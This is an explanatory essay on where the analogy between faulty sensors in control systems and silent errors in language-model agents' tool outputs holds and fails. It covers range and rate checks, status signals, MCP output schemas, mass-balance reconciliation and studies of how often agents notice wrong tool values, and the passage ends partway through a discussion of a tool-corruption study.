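# Where the sensor-fault analogy breaks down for the tool outputs of language-model agents

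## Faulty sensors in control loops and wrong tool outputs in agent loops

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of control engineering that keeps machines working safely after a part has failed. Much of it deals with sensors, because a controller acts on measurements, and a wrong measurement produces a wrong action even when every other part works. Engineers have developed several defences against bad readings, and modern airliners depend on them.

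A language-model agent depends on its inputs in a similar way. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling other software, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service. A *tool output* is whatever that software returns. The agent usually has no other view of the world it acts on, and a tool output can be wrong, just as a sensor reading can. Engineers' defences against faulty sensors may therefore seem worth borrowing, but whether they work on text is less obvious and depends on details of both loops.

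### The control loop

A thermostat is the standard simple example of a control loop. *ECE 486 Control Systems*, an introductory lecture course at the University of Illinois, names the parts. The plant is the system under control, here the room. A sensor measures the quantity of interest, here the temperature. The controller processes the reading and drives an actuator, the heater, which acts on the plant. If somebody opens a door and the temperature falls, the sensor detects the change and the controller turns on the heater without needing any information about the door.

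A plain thermostat uses the raw reading. Controllers for more complicated plants first combine their readings into a *state estimate*, the controller's best approximation of the plant's true condition. The Apollo spacecraft used one such method, the Kalman filter, for navigation.

Feedback corrects a great deal, but it does not correct the sensor, and a little algebra shows why. Let $R$ be the temperature on the dial and $Y$ the true temperature. $C$ and $P$ stand for how strongly the controller and the room respond, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ for disturbances such as the open door. The course's result, gathered into a single fraction, is

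$$Y = \frac{PC \cdot R + P \cdot D_1 + D_2}{1+PC}$$

As $C$ grows, the terms that contain it outweigh the others and $Y$ approaches $R$, so the room settles at the temperature on the dial despite the disturbances. If the sensor reads $Y + b$ instead of $Y$, the same steps give the same equation with $R - b$ in place of $R$. The effect of the disturbances still shrinks, but the room settles at $R - b$. A thermostat set to 20 degrees with a sensor that reads 2 degrees high will hold the room at 18, and a stronger controller will hold it there more firmly.

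Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the signal when nothing is wrong with the system being measured. In practice, most of the trouble comes from determining whether something is wrong with the system. If a thermometer reading jumps by 30 degrees, the thermometer may have broken, or the room may be on fire. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, call distinguishing a faulty sensor from a faulty machine the most significant challenge in their field.

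The faults themselves come in a few familiar shapes. With $X$ for the true value, the common ones look like this:

| Fault | The reading | In a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $X + b$, with $b$ constant | 2 degrees high all winter |
| Drift | $X + b(t)$, with an offset that changes over time | a little further out each month |
| Stuck value | a constant, whatever $X$ does | 19 degrees day and night |
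| Spike | brief jumps away from $X$ | one reading of 60 between two of 20 |
| Dropout | zero, or nothing at all | a broken wire |

Most sensor faults have physical causes that engineers can name. Balaban and colleagues describe a thermocouple, a temperature sensor made of two joined metals, whose bond to the surface degrades. The junction is then cooler than the body it should measure, so its readings are biased. Resistance thermometers that spend long periods at high temperature can drift by several degrees a year. *Fault Injection with Multiple Fault Patterns for Experimental Evaluation of Demand-Controlled Ventilation and Heating Systems* uses much the same list of faults for building sensors: offset, gain, stuck-at, out-of-bounds, white noise and data loss.

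Except for a complete loss of data, every entry on these lists describes a number that changes over time, and the error in the reading is also a number. An engineer can therefore add a bias or a drift to a clean recording and measure how large the fault must grow before a detector finds it. Balaban and colleagues did this with data from an electromechanical actuator.

### The agent loop

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark for shopping agents, write the agent's loop in three short equations. With words in place of their symbols, step $t$ looks like this:

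$$\text{action}_t = \text{agent}(\text{query}, \text{history}_t, \text{tools})$$

$$\text{output}_t = \text{environment}(\text{action}_t)$$

$$\text{history}_{t+1} = \text{history}_t \text{ followed by } \text{action}_t \text{ and } \text{output}_t$$

The model reads the user's query and the history so far and chooses an action, typically a tool call. The environment runs it and returns an output. The program appends the action and the output to the history, and the model chooses its next action from the longer history. The cycle repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps.

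In an agent loop, the tool corresponds to the control loop's sensor and the model to its controller. The history corresponds to the state estimate, though it is closer to a list of readings, because the update rule appends each output without weighing it against the others. Some tools are also actuators, since the same kind of call can look up an account balance or transfer money.

A bad value can also last longer in an agent loop than in a control loop. A thermostat takes a new reading every few moments, so the next reading soon replaces a bad one. An agent may call a tool only once, but the output stays in the history and influences each later choice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions fan tokens that run on a blockchain. A profile tool used to return "local sports" for this user, but after an update that gives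 too much weight to one word, it returns "blockchain". The label is plausible and has the right format, so the agent goes on to look for products for someone interested in blockchain.

### Loud and silent faults

A *loud fault* is a failure with a visible sign, such as the missing signal from a sensor with a broken wire or the timeout error from a tool that takes too long. A *silent fault* is a wrong value that arrives in the expected format with no error signal, such as the reading from the thermometer that is 2 degrees high or the label "blockchain".

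In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) created loud and silent faults to test agents. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, and each showed the agent an error message. In the silent faults, the call succeeded and the result kept its type and shape, but a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, a list lost an element, or a field changed. Agents treated loud faults as problems far more often than silent ones.

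A tool output can also mislead when every item in it is true. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". A thermometer reading is a single number, so it can't be incomplete in this way. Their audit of 15 scientific tools confirmed 91 silent failures, most often missing data or fields. They traced 52 of the 91 to the API, the interface through which programs query a database, and 25 to the wrapper, the code that adapts the API for an agent. They were looking for defects they already suspected, so the count is weak evidence of how often such tools fail, but it does show that faults can arise at several stages between the source and the agent.

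Whether a fault is loud or silent also depends on the software that receives it. If a thermostat's program fills a gap with the last reading, a dropout looks like a stuck value. Similarly, if a wrapper catches a timeout and returns an empty list, the agent's history shows the empty list and no sign of the timeout.

### The order of defences in a control system

A well-protected control system checks a sensor reading first on its own, then against a model of the plant, then against other channels that measure the same thing. It estimates the plant's state from the readings that pass. It then acts on that estimate or, if a measurement has been lost, falls back to a simpler mode that doesn't need it.

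In *Combining sensor monitoring and fault tolerant control to maintain flight control system functionalities*, Ossmann and Joos describe a design for airliners that follows this order closely. It protects two measurements, each taken by three sensors. One is airspeed, which determines how strongly the controls respond. The other is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which the computer uses to keep the aircraft from stalling.

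The first monitor checks whether each sensor's value and rate of change stay within limits, whether its output changes when its input does, and whether its signal has begun to oscillate. A second monitor feeds motion measurements and the controller's commands into a mathematical model of the aircraft to compute a *residual*, the difference between a reading and the value expected from a model or another reading. A residual near zero indicates a healthy sensor. If either monitor finds a fault in a sensor, the software excludes it from the calculation.

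The system then merges the remaining readings into one value. With three healthy sensors, it takes a weighted mix of the median and the two outer readings, so no single sensor can shift the result much. With one or two, it takes their mean, and with none, it passes on a constant.

The aircraft keeps its normal control law, the rule that turns readings into commands, as long as one sensor of each kind works. If all three angle-of-attack sensors fail, it falls back to a law without the direct angle-of-attack protections. If all the airspeed sensors fail, it falls back to a law designed to fly without airspeed. Earlier practice in that situation was to give the pilot direct control of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose.

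Ossmann and Joos tested the fault detection in simulation. It raised no false alarms in around 3,000 runs without faults and missed no faults in 3,000 more runs with them. Detection took 0.87 seconds on average and 11.04 at worst. The system achieved these excellent results with a detailed model of the aircraft and three instruments in the same airflow. A programmer could give an agent the same sequence of steps in an afternoon, but it would be harder to supply the equivalent of the model and the instruments.

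### Why people draw the analogy, and what it assumes

Control theory and language-model research have been borrowing from each other for some time. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) note in *When control meets large language models* that both fields steer a system towards a desired outcome, rely on feedback and seek stability under disturbance. The resemblance is closer for agents, because an agent acts, observes and acts again. But the published descriptions differ in where they place the error, and several do not account for silent faults.

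The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats an agent as a control system that observes only part of its environment. It defines the observation as a subset of the true state, $O_t \subset S_t$. Taken literally, this means an observation can be incomplete but never false. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) combine tool outputs and sensor observations in a single "information state" and derive conditions for stability. Their equation for tool outputs includes a delay but no error term. They include a term for ambiguity in messages from people and other agents, but set it to zero and leave it for later work.

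In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead treat the harness as the controller and the model as only a policy that it governs. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, passes on its tool calls and checks the results. One of their measures of reliability is control lag, the number of steps between the detection of an anomaly and the arrival of a correction at the model. Their examples of anomalies are a tool failure, a malformed output and an empty result. Because control lag is counted from detection, it doesn't cover a plausible wrong value that nobody detects.

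*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models that supervise physical systems, makes the most explicit attempt to include error in the mathematics. It matches each defect of the model to a known problem in networked control: slow inference to delay, a failed API call to a lost packet, and hallucination, meaning a confident but false output, to a bounded disturbance. The model supplies settings $\theta$ to a fast conventional controller, and its error is the difference $\delta$ between those settings and the ideal ones. Du and Chan argue that the whole system stays within bounds if the chance that $\delta$ exceeds any given size stays below a known limit, the controller's command changes by no more than a fixed multiple of $\delta$, and the conventional loop tolerates bounded disturbances.

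Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and later in the survey they concede that the model's error is "not yet a bounded disturbance". Models assign high probabilities to wrong outputs too, so those probabilities don't show how often the models are wrong.

Their $\delta$ describes errors by the model. Extending it to tool outputs assumes that errors in those outputs have a size, that the size has a known limit, and that small errors cause small changes in what the agent does. Some tool faults fit these assumptions. If a price is 20 percent too high, the error has a size, and a designer can work out its effect on an order. But the step from "local sports" to "blockchain" has no agreed size, and one wrong digit in an account number is a tiny change to the text that sends the payment to a stranger. Du and Chan also prefer to put a certified controller between the model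 and the machine to absorb remaining errors, whereas an agent that issues refunds may have no such safeguard.

### When a defence carries over

Agent designers can still borrow defences from control engineering, but a defence carries over only where the conditions that make it work for sensors also hold for the tool output. For example, a rate-of-change check works on a thermometer because the air in a room can warm only so fast and the thermometer keeps taking readings. To use the same check on a tool output, a designer needs a similar limit on how fast the true value can change, and a series of outputs to compare.

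Where the sensor-fault analogy breaks down depends on the tool, since "tool output" is a loose category. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, follows an exact rule, so a second program can recompute it. An API that reports a weather station's temperature delivers a sensor reading as text, and much of what engineers do for sensors applies to it with little change. A customer's interest label comes from a program that somebody else maintains and may have changed recently. A web page can contain anything its author chose to write. A single agent may use all four in one task, and a defence that works for the weather station can be useless for the web page.

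## Range, rate and status checks

The simplest defences check one sensor at a time, without a model of the plant or a second instrument. They require known limits on what the sensor can plausibly read, and they work better if the sensor can signal its own failure.

### Limits on the value and its rate of change

IOOS, the US programme that coordinates ocean observation, publishes a manual of such checks for sensors that measure the temperature and saltiness of sea water (IOOS, 2020). The software first checks that a message has arrived on time and has the right structure, such as a length of 128 characters. A well-formed message with a wrong temperature passes this syntax test.

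A range test comes next, with two sets of limits. The outer limits are the lowest and highest values the sensor can output, and a reading beyond them fails. Operators can add narrower limits based on local knowledge, and a reading beyond those counts as suspect. IOOS gives −2.5 to 40 °C as an example of a worldwide range for sea-water temperature. A seasonal version might allow only 12 to 18 °C in spring.

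Other tests compare a reading with its neighbours in time. The spike test compares a value with the average of the readings on either side of it. In the manual's example, a difference of more than 3 °C is suspect and more than 8 °C is a failure. The rate-of-change test flags any jump larger than three standard deviations of the previous 25 hours' readings. The flat-line test is meant to detect a stuck sensor, and it marks three equal readings in a row as suspect and five as a failure.

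A range test misses many faults, but it limits the size of the ones it misses. Suppose the true value $X$ lies between the limits $a$ and $b$, and the sensor adds an error $e$. The reading passes only if

$$a \le X + e \le b$$

The true value and the reading then both lie in the same interval, so the error can't be larger than the interval is wide:

$$|e| \le b - a$$

An undetected error could be as large as 42.5 degrees with the worldwide limits, which is a poor guarantee, but at most 6 degrees with the spring limits. The guarantee holds only if the true value stays between the limits, which physics and long records give good reason to expect for sea water.

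Narrow limits can flag correct readings, because real conditions sometimes change quickly. IOOS warns that a low threshold for the rate of change triggers too many false alarms and a high one makes the test ineffective. After a jump, the test also can't show which of the two readings is wrong. Slow drift is even harder to catch, and IOOS concedes that automated real-time checks most likely can't detect it. A thermostat that reads 2 degrees high all winter would pass every test described here.

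### Signals that carry their own status

Many industrial sensors send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). The bottom of the scale is 4 mA and the top is 20 mA, so on a scale from 0 to 100 °C, a current $I$ stands for the temperature

$$T = 100 \times \frac{I - 4}{16}$$

and 12 mA means 50 °C. A broken wire carries no current. Since even the lowest reading requires 4 mA, a current near zero can't be a measurement, and the controller can treat it as a fault. If the scale started at 0 mA instead, a broken wire would look like a temperature of 0 °C.

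A transmitter, the device that converts the measurement into a current, can also signal a fault it has detected in itself by moving the current outside the normal band. According to Instrumentation Tools, some manufacturers used to signal faults at 3.75 mA and others at 3.6 mA or less, which made the signal hard for control systems to use. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, set common levels in its recommendation NE 43. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) describes failure information as an indispensable part of a sensor's status signals. Texas Instruments (2023) gives the fault levels as below 3.6 mA and above 21 mA. Electrical Volt's *What is NAMUR NE 43?* gives the range for valid measurements as 3.8 to 20.5 mA, so a small gap separates fault signals from readings slightly beyond the scale.

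Airliner systems send data with a *validity status*, which shows whether software may use it. Under ARINC 429, a common standard for data links between aircraft systems, each value travels in a 32-bit word, and two of those bits hold its status. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes the four settings. "Normal operation" means that the sending unit detected no problem with the data. "Failure warning" means that it detected a failure that makes the data unreliable, and "no computed data" means that it couldn't compute a reliable value for some other reason. "Functional test" marks test output, which other systems treat as invalid in flight. A receiving computer can discard an invalid value without knowing anything about airspeed or altitude.

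A status flag is only as reliable as the sender's tests of itself. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) covers an accident on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet in October 2008. One of its three air-data units began to output brief, wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to false spikes in the angle of attack and pitched the nose down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The unit's built-in tests had not flagged the wrong air data as invalid, according to the findings listed in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

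A range check on the unit's output would not have stopped the spikes. The first angle-of-attack spike was 50.6°, which is within the unit's output range of −40° to +90°. In normal flight, the angle stays between 1° and 10°, so tighter limits would have caught the spike. But the computers need this sensor most when the angle rises above its normal range, because a high angle can lead to a stall.

When a value deviated suddenly, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. FlightGlobal reports that this defence couldn't correctly handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

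### The same checks on tool outputs

Most of these checks have a direct counterpart in agent software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools, offers good examples. When its current specification came out in July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool to have an optional output schema, a machine-readable list of the fields in its result and their types. If a tool has a schema, the server that runs the tool must return results that match it, and the client, the program on the agent's side, should check that they do. In the specification's example, a weather tool's result must contain a temperature, a description of conditions and the humidity. The check fails if the temperature is missing or is a word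 instead of a number.

A schema can turn a silent fault into a reported error. *Structured Output*, a guide to Model Context Protocol's official Python SDK, gives the example of a weather service that stops sending humidity. The SDK checks the incomplete record against the schema and returns an error to the agent instead. This helps considerably, because missing data and missing fields were the most common silent failures in Singh and colleagues' audit of scientific tools. But the check doesn't catch all of them, because a list of only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records has the same fields and types as the full list.

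The weather tool's schema requires only that the temperature be a number, so a value of 2,250 °C would pass. Developers write these schemas in JSON Schema, which also lets them set a minimum and a maximum. Limits of −90 and 60 °C would give the tool about the same protection as the range test for sea water.

Whether a range check catches a mistake in units depends on the limits. The specification's example gives humidity as a percentage, 65, while the Python guide uses a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.83. A range check catches the mistake if a tool returns 65 where the scale ends at 1. But if the tool returns 0.83 where the client expects a percentage, the value passes because it is between 0 and 100, and the agent concludes that the air is almost perfectly dry. The schema includes the unit in a free-text description, which the validator doesn't compare with the value.

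Tools also have a counterpart to the status bits. Web services have long returned numeric codes, such as 404 for a missing page and 503 for an unavailable service. MCP adds an `isError` field. If an API call fails or an input is invalid, the tool sets it to true and explains the problem in text, which the client should pass to the model. An unknown tool name or a malformed request instead produces a protocol error, which the client may pass to the model but doesn't have to.

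When `isError` is false, however, it carries less information than "normal operation" does on an aircraft. An air-data unit tests itself, even if its tests missed the spikes on flight 72, while a typical tool reports no error because its code ran to the end. IOOS's "not evaluated" flag, for data that nobody has tested, would describe most tool outputs better than "pass". MCP's flag also has no equivalent of "functional test", so a tool connected by mistake to a practice database would return invented customers with the same flag as real ones.

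The Python guide includes an example of a useless result with no error. If a programmer returns a certain kind of object without declaring its fields, the kit creates no schema and sends the model the object's type and memory address as a line of text. For a weather station lookup, that line contains neither the station's name nor whether it is online. A person would see at once that something had gone wrong, but no check in the protocol would fail.

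### A top-selling store with the wrong name

Suppose that a retail chain wants to give a bonus to the staff of the store with the highest sales in October. The right answer is Mill Lane, with sales of £48,210. The agent queries the sales database, which matches the sales to an outdated list of store numbers and returns Harbour Street, £48,210. The designer has been careful and applies five checks:

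| Check | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error flag | the query finished without an error | pass |
| Schema | the name is text and the amount is a number | pass |
| Range | the amount lies between £0 and £200,000 | pass |
| Rate of change | the amount is within 30 percent of September's highest | pass |
| Allowed values | the name is on the chain's list of stores | pass |

The range and rate checks can't catch the error, because the amount is correct. The name only has to pass the last check, and it does because Harbour Street is a real store. If the chain has 40 stores, that check would accept any of the 39 wrong names. With sea water, an operator could reduce the possible error by setting narrower limits, but the designer here can't shorten the list, because any of the 40 stores might have had the best October. Comparing the name with September's top store wouldn't help much either,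 because it is normal for the top store to change.

A better measure of distance between pieces of text may not solve this. Edit distance, one of several such measures, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. "Austria" and "Australia" are 2 changes apart, while "UK" and "United Kingdom" are 12 apart, so two different countries can be closer than two names for the same country.

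Embeddings handle that case better. An embedding represents a text as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. But a plausible wrong answer usually has a similar meaning to the right one. Two branches of the same chain in the same town, with similar names, will probably lie so close together that comparing embeddings won't catch the mix-up, and the bonus will still go to the wrong people.

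A range check on text would need a measure of distance that grows with the seriousness of the mistake, and a reference point to measure from. For water temperature, the designer has both before any reading arrives, because distance is measured in degrees and the true value must lie within a known band. For the store name, the only useful reference point is the right name, which the agent called the tool to find out. Ordered labels are a partial exception. If a support ticket can have low, medium or high priority, "medium" is closer to "high" than "low" is, so a designer can reasonably flag a jump from low to high.

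### How often agents notice wrong values by themselves

A value that passes every automatic check still reaches the language model, which may detect that something is odd. Kraishan measured how often this happens in 1,920 trials, with six models working through 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark. The tasks ran in small simulated environments, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service.

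The models formed three pairs, each with one model that reasons at length before it answers: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. In each trial, Kraishan injected one of the three loud faults described earlier, a silent fault, or no fault. In some trials the intended fault never occurred, usually because the agent never called the tool concerned. Excluding these left 1,694 trials.

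Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input was the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether there was a fault. Its judgments matched Kraishan's hand coding on 85.9 percent of 92 trials.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with a loud fault and 58.8 percent of trials with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had succeeded. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of one another, although each fault requires a different response. Kraishan's explanation for the gap between loud and silent faults is that an agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the task, but needs some expectation of the right value to recognise a wrong one.

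The 58.8 percent probably flatters the agents. If they raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not a value is wrong, some of their apparent detections are luck. A rough correction removes the 26.8 percent of cases in which they would have complained anyway:

$$\frac{58.8 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 0.44$$

On that assumption, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in about 44 percent of the remaining cases.

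More reasoning didn't help. On faulty trials, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their partners and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in how often they recovered. Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. They detected 60.6 percent of silent faults without this instruction and 59.6 percent with it, which is practically no change.

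Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the trials. Kraishan found that 60.4 percent of runs with a silent fault ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model on the same task, compared with 63.3 percent for pairs of clean runs. A matching final state can still hide an error, because the fault changed only what the agent read, and an agent can tell a customer the wrong balance without changing the account.

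The study used only 24 tasks, so the 95 percent interval for silent faults is wide, from 45.7 to 71.2 percent. Kraishan stopped each trial after 15 tool calls, and 27 percent of trials reached that cap, which affects the recovery figures most. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it. None of the six models is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer agents. The gap between loud and silent faults is stronger evidence than either rate, because both rates come from the same models and tasks.

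A second experiment, with more recent models, found a similar pattern. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 16 simulated tools. The models succeeded 97.9 percent of the time under normal conditions, 68.8 percent when the tools had runtime problems such as timeouts, and 45.5 percent when the returned content was incomplete, corrupted or mixed with competing values. In a sample of 60 results with missing evidence, a human could recover at least part of the answer in 41, so some of the models' failures were on tasks that nobody could have completed. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools report, in machine-readable form, where their data came from, how fresh it is and whether the call worked.

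### Numbers, dates and identifiers

A defender of the sensor analogy can fairly reply that store names are a hard case. Much of what tools return is numbers, dates and identifiers, and the engineers' checks work about as well on these as on sensor readings. Latitudes lie between −90 and 90 degrees, a birth date can't be in the future, and the total on an electricity meter shouldn't fall.

The wrapper around the tool can log past outputs to provide the earlier values that a rate check needs. If an exchange rate has moved by less than 1 percent a day all year and today's rate differs from yesterday's by 30 percent, the wrapper can flag today's rate before the model reads it.

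Identifiers are text, but many have a strict format, so software can reject an order number with a missing digit. Some also contain a check digit, computed from the other digits. The check digit in a bank card number lets software detect any single wrong digit, but not whether a valid number belongs to the right customer.

Kraishan gives three examples of wrong values that an agent would have to notice from the content alone, and a program could easily catch two of them. A range check would catch a fuel level greater than the tank's capacity, and a comparison with the logged copy would catch a list that has lost an item since the last call. Catching the third, a stock symbol that belongs to a different company from the one the user asked about, requires a trusted table of companies and symbols. Kraishan recommends validating values as they enter the agent's context. This seems right, since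 a program applies a range check every time, while the agents missed 41 percent of silent faults.

Even for numbers, range checks find only large errors, as is also true for sensor readings. If an account holds £1,000 and the tool returns £1,400, an error of the size that Kraishan injected, the returned balance is still within any sensible limits.

Somebody also has to choose the limits. IOOS can assume that the operator of an ocean sensor knows the local water, but the designer of an agent often connects tools that other people wrote, without knowing which values are normal for their fields. Limits that are too narrow will reject true values when something unusual has happened, so it is often better to pass on a doubtful value with a warning than to discard it. A day's sales far above the usual range may be a software fault or the shop's best day ever, and the IOOS label for such readings,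 "suspect or of high interest", covers both cases.

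## Physical laws and written rules as consistency checks

A range check tests one reading at a time, so it can't catch a wrong value that falls within the normal range. Engineers catch many such values by comparing readings with one another. If a physical law links several quantities and their readings violate it, at least one of them is wrong, even if each is plausible on its own.

Chemical plants have checked their instruments against physical laws since the 1960s. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* describes the method, which combines measurements with mass and energy balances to find faulty instruments and improve the other readings. Physical laws don't constrain most tool outputs, but the rules people have built into many kinds of data might serve as a substitute, as might a language model's own predictions of what a tool will return.

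### Four flow meters and two balances

Suppose that water enters a plant through one pipe at a rate $F_1$. The pipe splits into two branches, with flows $F_2$ and $F_3$. The second branch runs through a heater and comes out at a rate $F_4$. If no water leaks or builds up anywhere, then

$$F_1 = F_2 + F_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_3 = F_4$$

The four meters read 100.2, 60.1, 45.0 and 40.2 litres per minute, and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. None of the readings looks odd alone. The residual of each balance is what remains after subtracting one side from the other:

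$$r_1 = F_1 - F_2 - F_3 = 100.2 - 60.1 - 45.0 = -4.9$$

$$r_2 = F_3 - F_4 = 45.0 - 40.2 = 4.8$$

Even with healthy meters, noise would keep the residuals from being exactly zero, so the engineer needs to know how large a residual noise can produce. The variances of independent errors add up. Three meters contribute to $r_1$ and two to $r_2$, which gives standard deviations of

$$\sigma_1 = 0.5\sqrt{3} \approx 0.87 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_2 = 0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$$

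The residuals are therefore 5.7 and 6.8 standard deviations from zero. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) reviews tests of this kind and gives a formula for the alarm threshold. For two balances and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 2.2 standard deviations, so both residuals trigger the alarm.

Both balances are broken, and $F_3$ is the only flow that appears in both, so if only one meter is faulty, it must be the one on $F_3$. An error in $F_1$ or $F_2$ would break only the first balance, and an error in $F_4$ would break only the second. The sizes of the imbalances also fit, because an $F_3$ meter that reads about 4.8 too high would lower $r_1$ and raise $r_2$ by that amount.

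The engineer can then estimate the correct value from the other readings. Subtracting $F_2$ from $F_1$ gives 40.1, and $F_4$ is 40.2, so the true flow is close to 40.2. The plant can use that value until somebody repairs the meter.

This diagnosis assumes a single fault. The same readings would appear if $F_3$ were right, $F_1$ were 4.9 too low and $F_4$ were 4.8 too low. Engineers prefer the simpler explanation because the alternative requires two meters to fail together by almost the same amount.

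### What the flow check depends on

Mass is conserved in every plant, so nobody has to write a new law for each one. The engineer does need to know how the pipes connect and what happens inside the equipment. In an ammonia plant, for example, one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia, and the balance equations have to include those ratios. They also need an extra term if a tank is filling or emptying.

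The engineer also has to know how noisy the meters are. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5, both residuals would be less than one standard deviation from zero and the engineer would miss the fault. Tamhane and Mah assume that the noise is known, and explain that engineers can estimate it fairly accurately from past data if the plant runs steadily.

Finding the faulty meter requires overlapping balances. In the four-meter plant, $F_1$ and $F_2$ appear only in the first balance, so an error in one looks exactly like an error in the other. Tamhane and Mah show the same problem in a unit with four streams and one total balance, where all four measurements get the same score.

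Other knowledge can sometimes help identify the faulty measurement when the test cannot. In their ammonia example, the test gave the same score to two hydrogen measurements, one in the feed and one after the separator. Discarding the measurement after the separator led to impossible negative hydrogen flows in five streams, while discarding the one in the feed gave reasonable values everywhere.

When a balance doesn't close, the cause may be a faulty meter, a leaking pipe, or a mistake in how the engineer wrote the balance. Greg Stanley and Associates warn that large undetected errors can make the adjusted readings worse than the raw ones, because the adjustment spreads the error to the readings of working meters.

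### Rules that people build into data

Nothing in nature stops a database from returning the wrong store. But accountants and programmers have long built invariants into their records, and a program can test them in much the same way as a flow balance:

| Rule | What must hold | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-entry totals | total debits equal total credits | an amount entered on one side only | a payment entered under the wrong customer |
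| Checksum | the code computed from a file matches the code sent with it | a file damaged on the way | a file that was already wrong when the sender computed the code |
| Row count | the number of rows received matches the number at the source | a list of 1,000 records out of 10,000 | the right number of rows from the wrong month |
| Foreign key | every store number in the sales table exists in the store table | a sale at a store that doesn't exist | a sale credited to another real store |

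A row count catches the incomplete list that passed the schema check in the previous section. These rules are better than flow balances in one respect. Two meters on the same pipe nearly always disagree slightly, so the engineer has to tolerate small residuals, but a ledger has no noise, so a difference of one penny is enough to signal a problem.

The weakness of written rules is that they hold only because software maintains them. If a programmer changes that software, correct data can break the old rule, or wrong data can satisfy it. The rules also test only whether records agree with one another, so a ledger still balances when nobody records a sale. By contrast, if water leaves through an unmetered pipe, the other meters still show a shortfall.

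An agent may also receive too little data to test a rule. The query for the store with the highest October sales returned one name and one amount, and no rule relates the two. To use the monthly total as a check, the designer would have to fetch the sales of all 40 stores, and even then the total would not reveal the mistake.

### Faults that leave the total unchanged

A little algebra shows which faults a balance misses. Let $x$ be the list of true values, $f$ the list of errors and $y = x + f$ the list of readings. A balance is a list of weights $v$ for which the weighted sum of the true values is zero, so $v \cdot x = 0$. The check computes the same sum from the readings:

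$$v \cdot y = v \cdot x + v \cdot f = v \cdot f$$

The check misses any fault $f$ with $v \cdot f = 0$, however large. For the balance $F_1 = F_2 + F_3$, the weights are $v = (1, -1, -1)$. If $F_2$ reads 5 too high and $F_3$ reads 5 too low, the errors cancel and the residual doesn't change.

Additional balances shrink this blind spot. For example, $F_3 = F_4$ would catch the error in $F_3$. In general, $n$ readings with $k$ independent balances can be wrong in $n - k$ independent ways without violating any balance. The four-meter plant has two such ways. $F_1$ and $F_2$ could both read high by the same amount, or $F_1$, $F_3$ and $F_4$ could.

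Two meters drift by matching amounts only by coincidence, because each drifts for its own physical reasons. If the meters are noisy, though, their errors can pass a check without matching exactly. In an example from Tamhane and Mah, two measurements are wrong, but three balances all pass when tested separately because the errors roughly cancel. Tests that combine the three balances find the errors.

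In data, one ordinary mistake can produce two errors that cancel exactly. Suppose that the outdated list of store numbers has Mill Lane and Harbour Street the wrong way round. Each store then receives the other's sales:

| | True value | Returned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | £48,210 | £31,540 | −£16,670 |
| Harbour Street | £31,540 | £48,210 | +£16,670 |
| Other 38 stores | £1,020,250 | £1,020,250 | £0 |
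| Total | £1,100,000 | £1,100,000 | £0 |

The errors are equal and opposite because both come from the same two numbers. The total matches exactly, and so would the average, the maximum and the row count, because none of them depends on which store goes with which figure. A program could sort the sales column without sorting the names column, and all these checks would still pass.

A designer can build a rule that does depend on the pairing. One option is to multiply each store's sales by its store number before adding them up. If Mill Lane is store 12 and Harbour Street is store 31, the swap changes the result by

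$$(31 - 12) \times 16{,}670 = 316{,}730$$

which is hard to miss. But somebody has to supply the correct weighted total for comparison. If the same database computes it from the same outdated list, the two figures will agree.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents on a very similar mistake. In their leading example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but the wrong store. Their software altered the results of successful tool calls but left the source tables unchanged, so an agent could still find the right answer by checking the rows.

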